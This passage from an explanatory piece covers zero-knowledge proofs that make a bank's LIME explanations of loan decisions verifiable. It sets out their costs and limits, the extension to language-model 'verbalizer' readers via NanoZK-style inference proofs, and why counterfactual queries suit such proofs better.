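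ExpProof also limits the bank's control over LIME's random variations of the customer's data. Otherwise, a bank could keep drawing new ones until it got an explanation it liked. The bank commits to a secret random number in advance, the customer sends another, and the software uses their sum to generate the variations, so neither side can steer the result. The same method would work for a verbalizer, which also relies on random choices, and would stop the developer from picking one explanation out of 20.

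With 300 variations per explanation, the bank needed at most about a minute and a half to produce a proof on a 64-processor server, and the customer needed about 0.12 seconds to check it. These times are for small models; the neural networks had only two layers of 16 units and used 14 to 23 input features.

A proof can be valid even when the explanation is useless. If an applicant is far below the approval threshold, the model may reject every variation that LIME tries, leaving no difference in outcomes for LIME to explain. Yadav and colleagues address this with a version of LIME that first searches for a nearby case the model decides differently, which raised the time per proof from about 1.2 to 4.9 minutes. They also state that explanations need to be faithful and stable as well as verifiable, and that their proofs cover only verifiability. The proofs also don't show how the bank trained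 its model, which would require a separate proof of training.

Extending the approach to readers would be much harder. *NanoZK* (2026) describes proofs that a provider ran a particular language model on a particular input, without revealing the weights or activations to auditors. In principle, a developer could use such proofs to show that a committed verbalizer produced a text from an activation in a committed target model, but it would have to prove both models' computations. The proofs would rule out a forged or edited text. They would not make the text more accurate, because a correctly run verbalizer can still invent details.

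Proofs would be more useful for the kind of question that Bordt and colleagues recommend. The applicant could ask for the loan model's decision on her application with the late payments removed, along with a proof that the committed model produced it. A valid proof would settle whether that model would have approved her without the late payments, because the model's output is the fact in dispute. She wouldn't need a reader, and she, rather than the lender, would have chosen the question.
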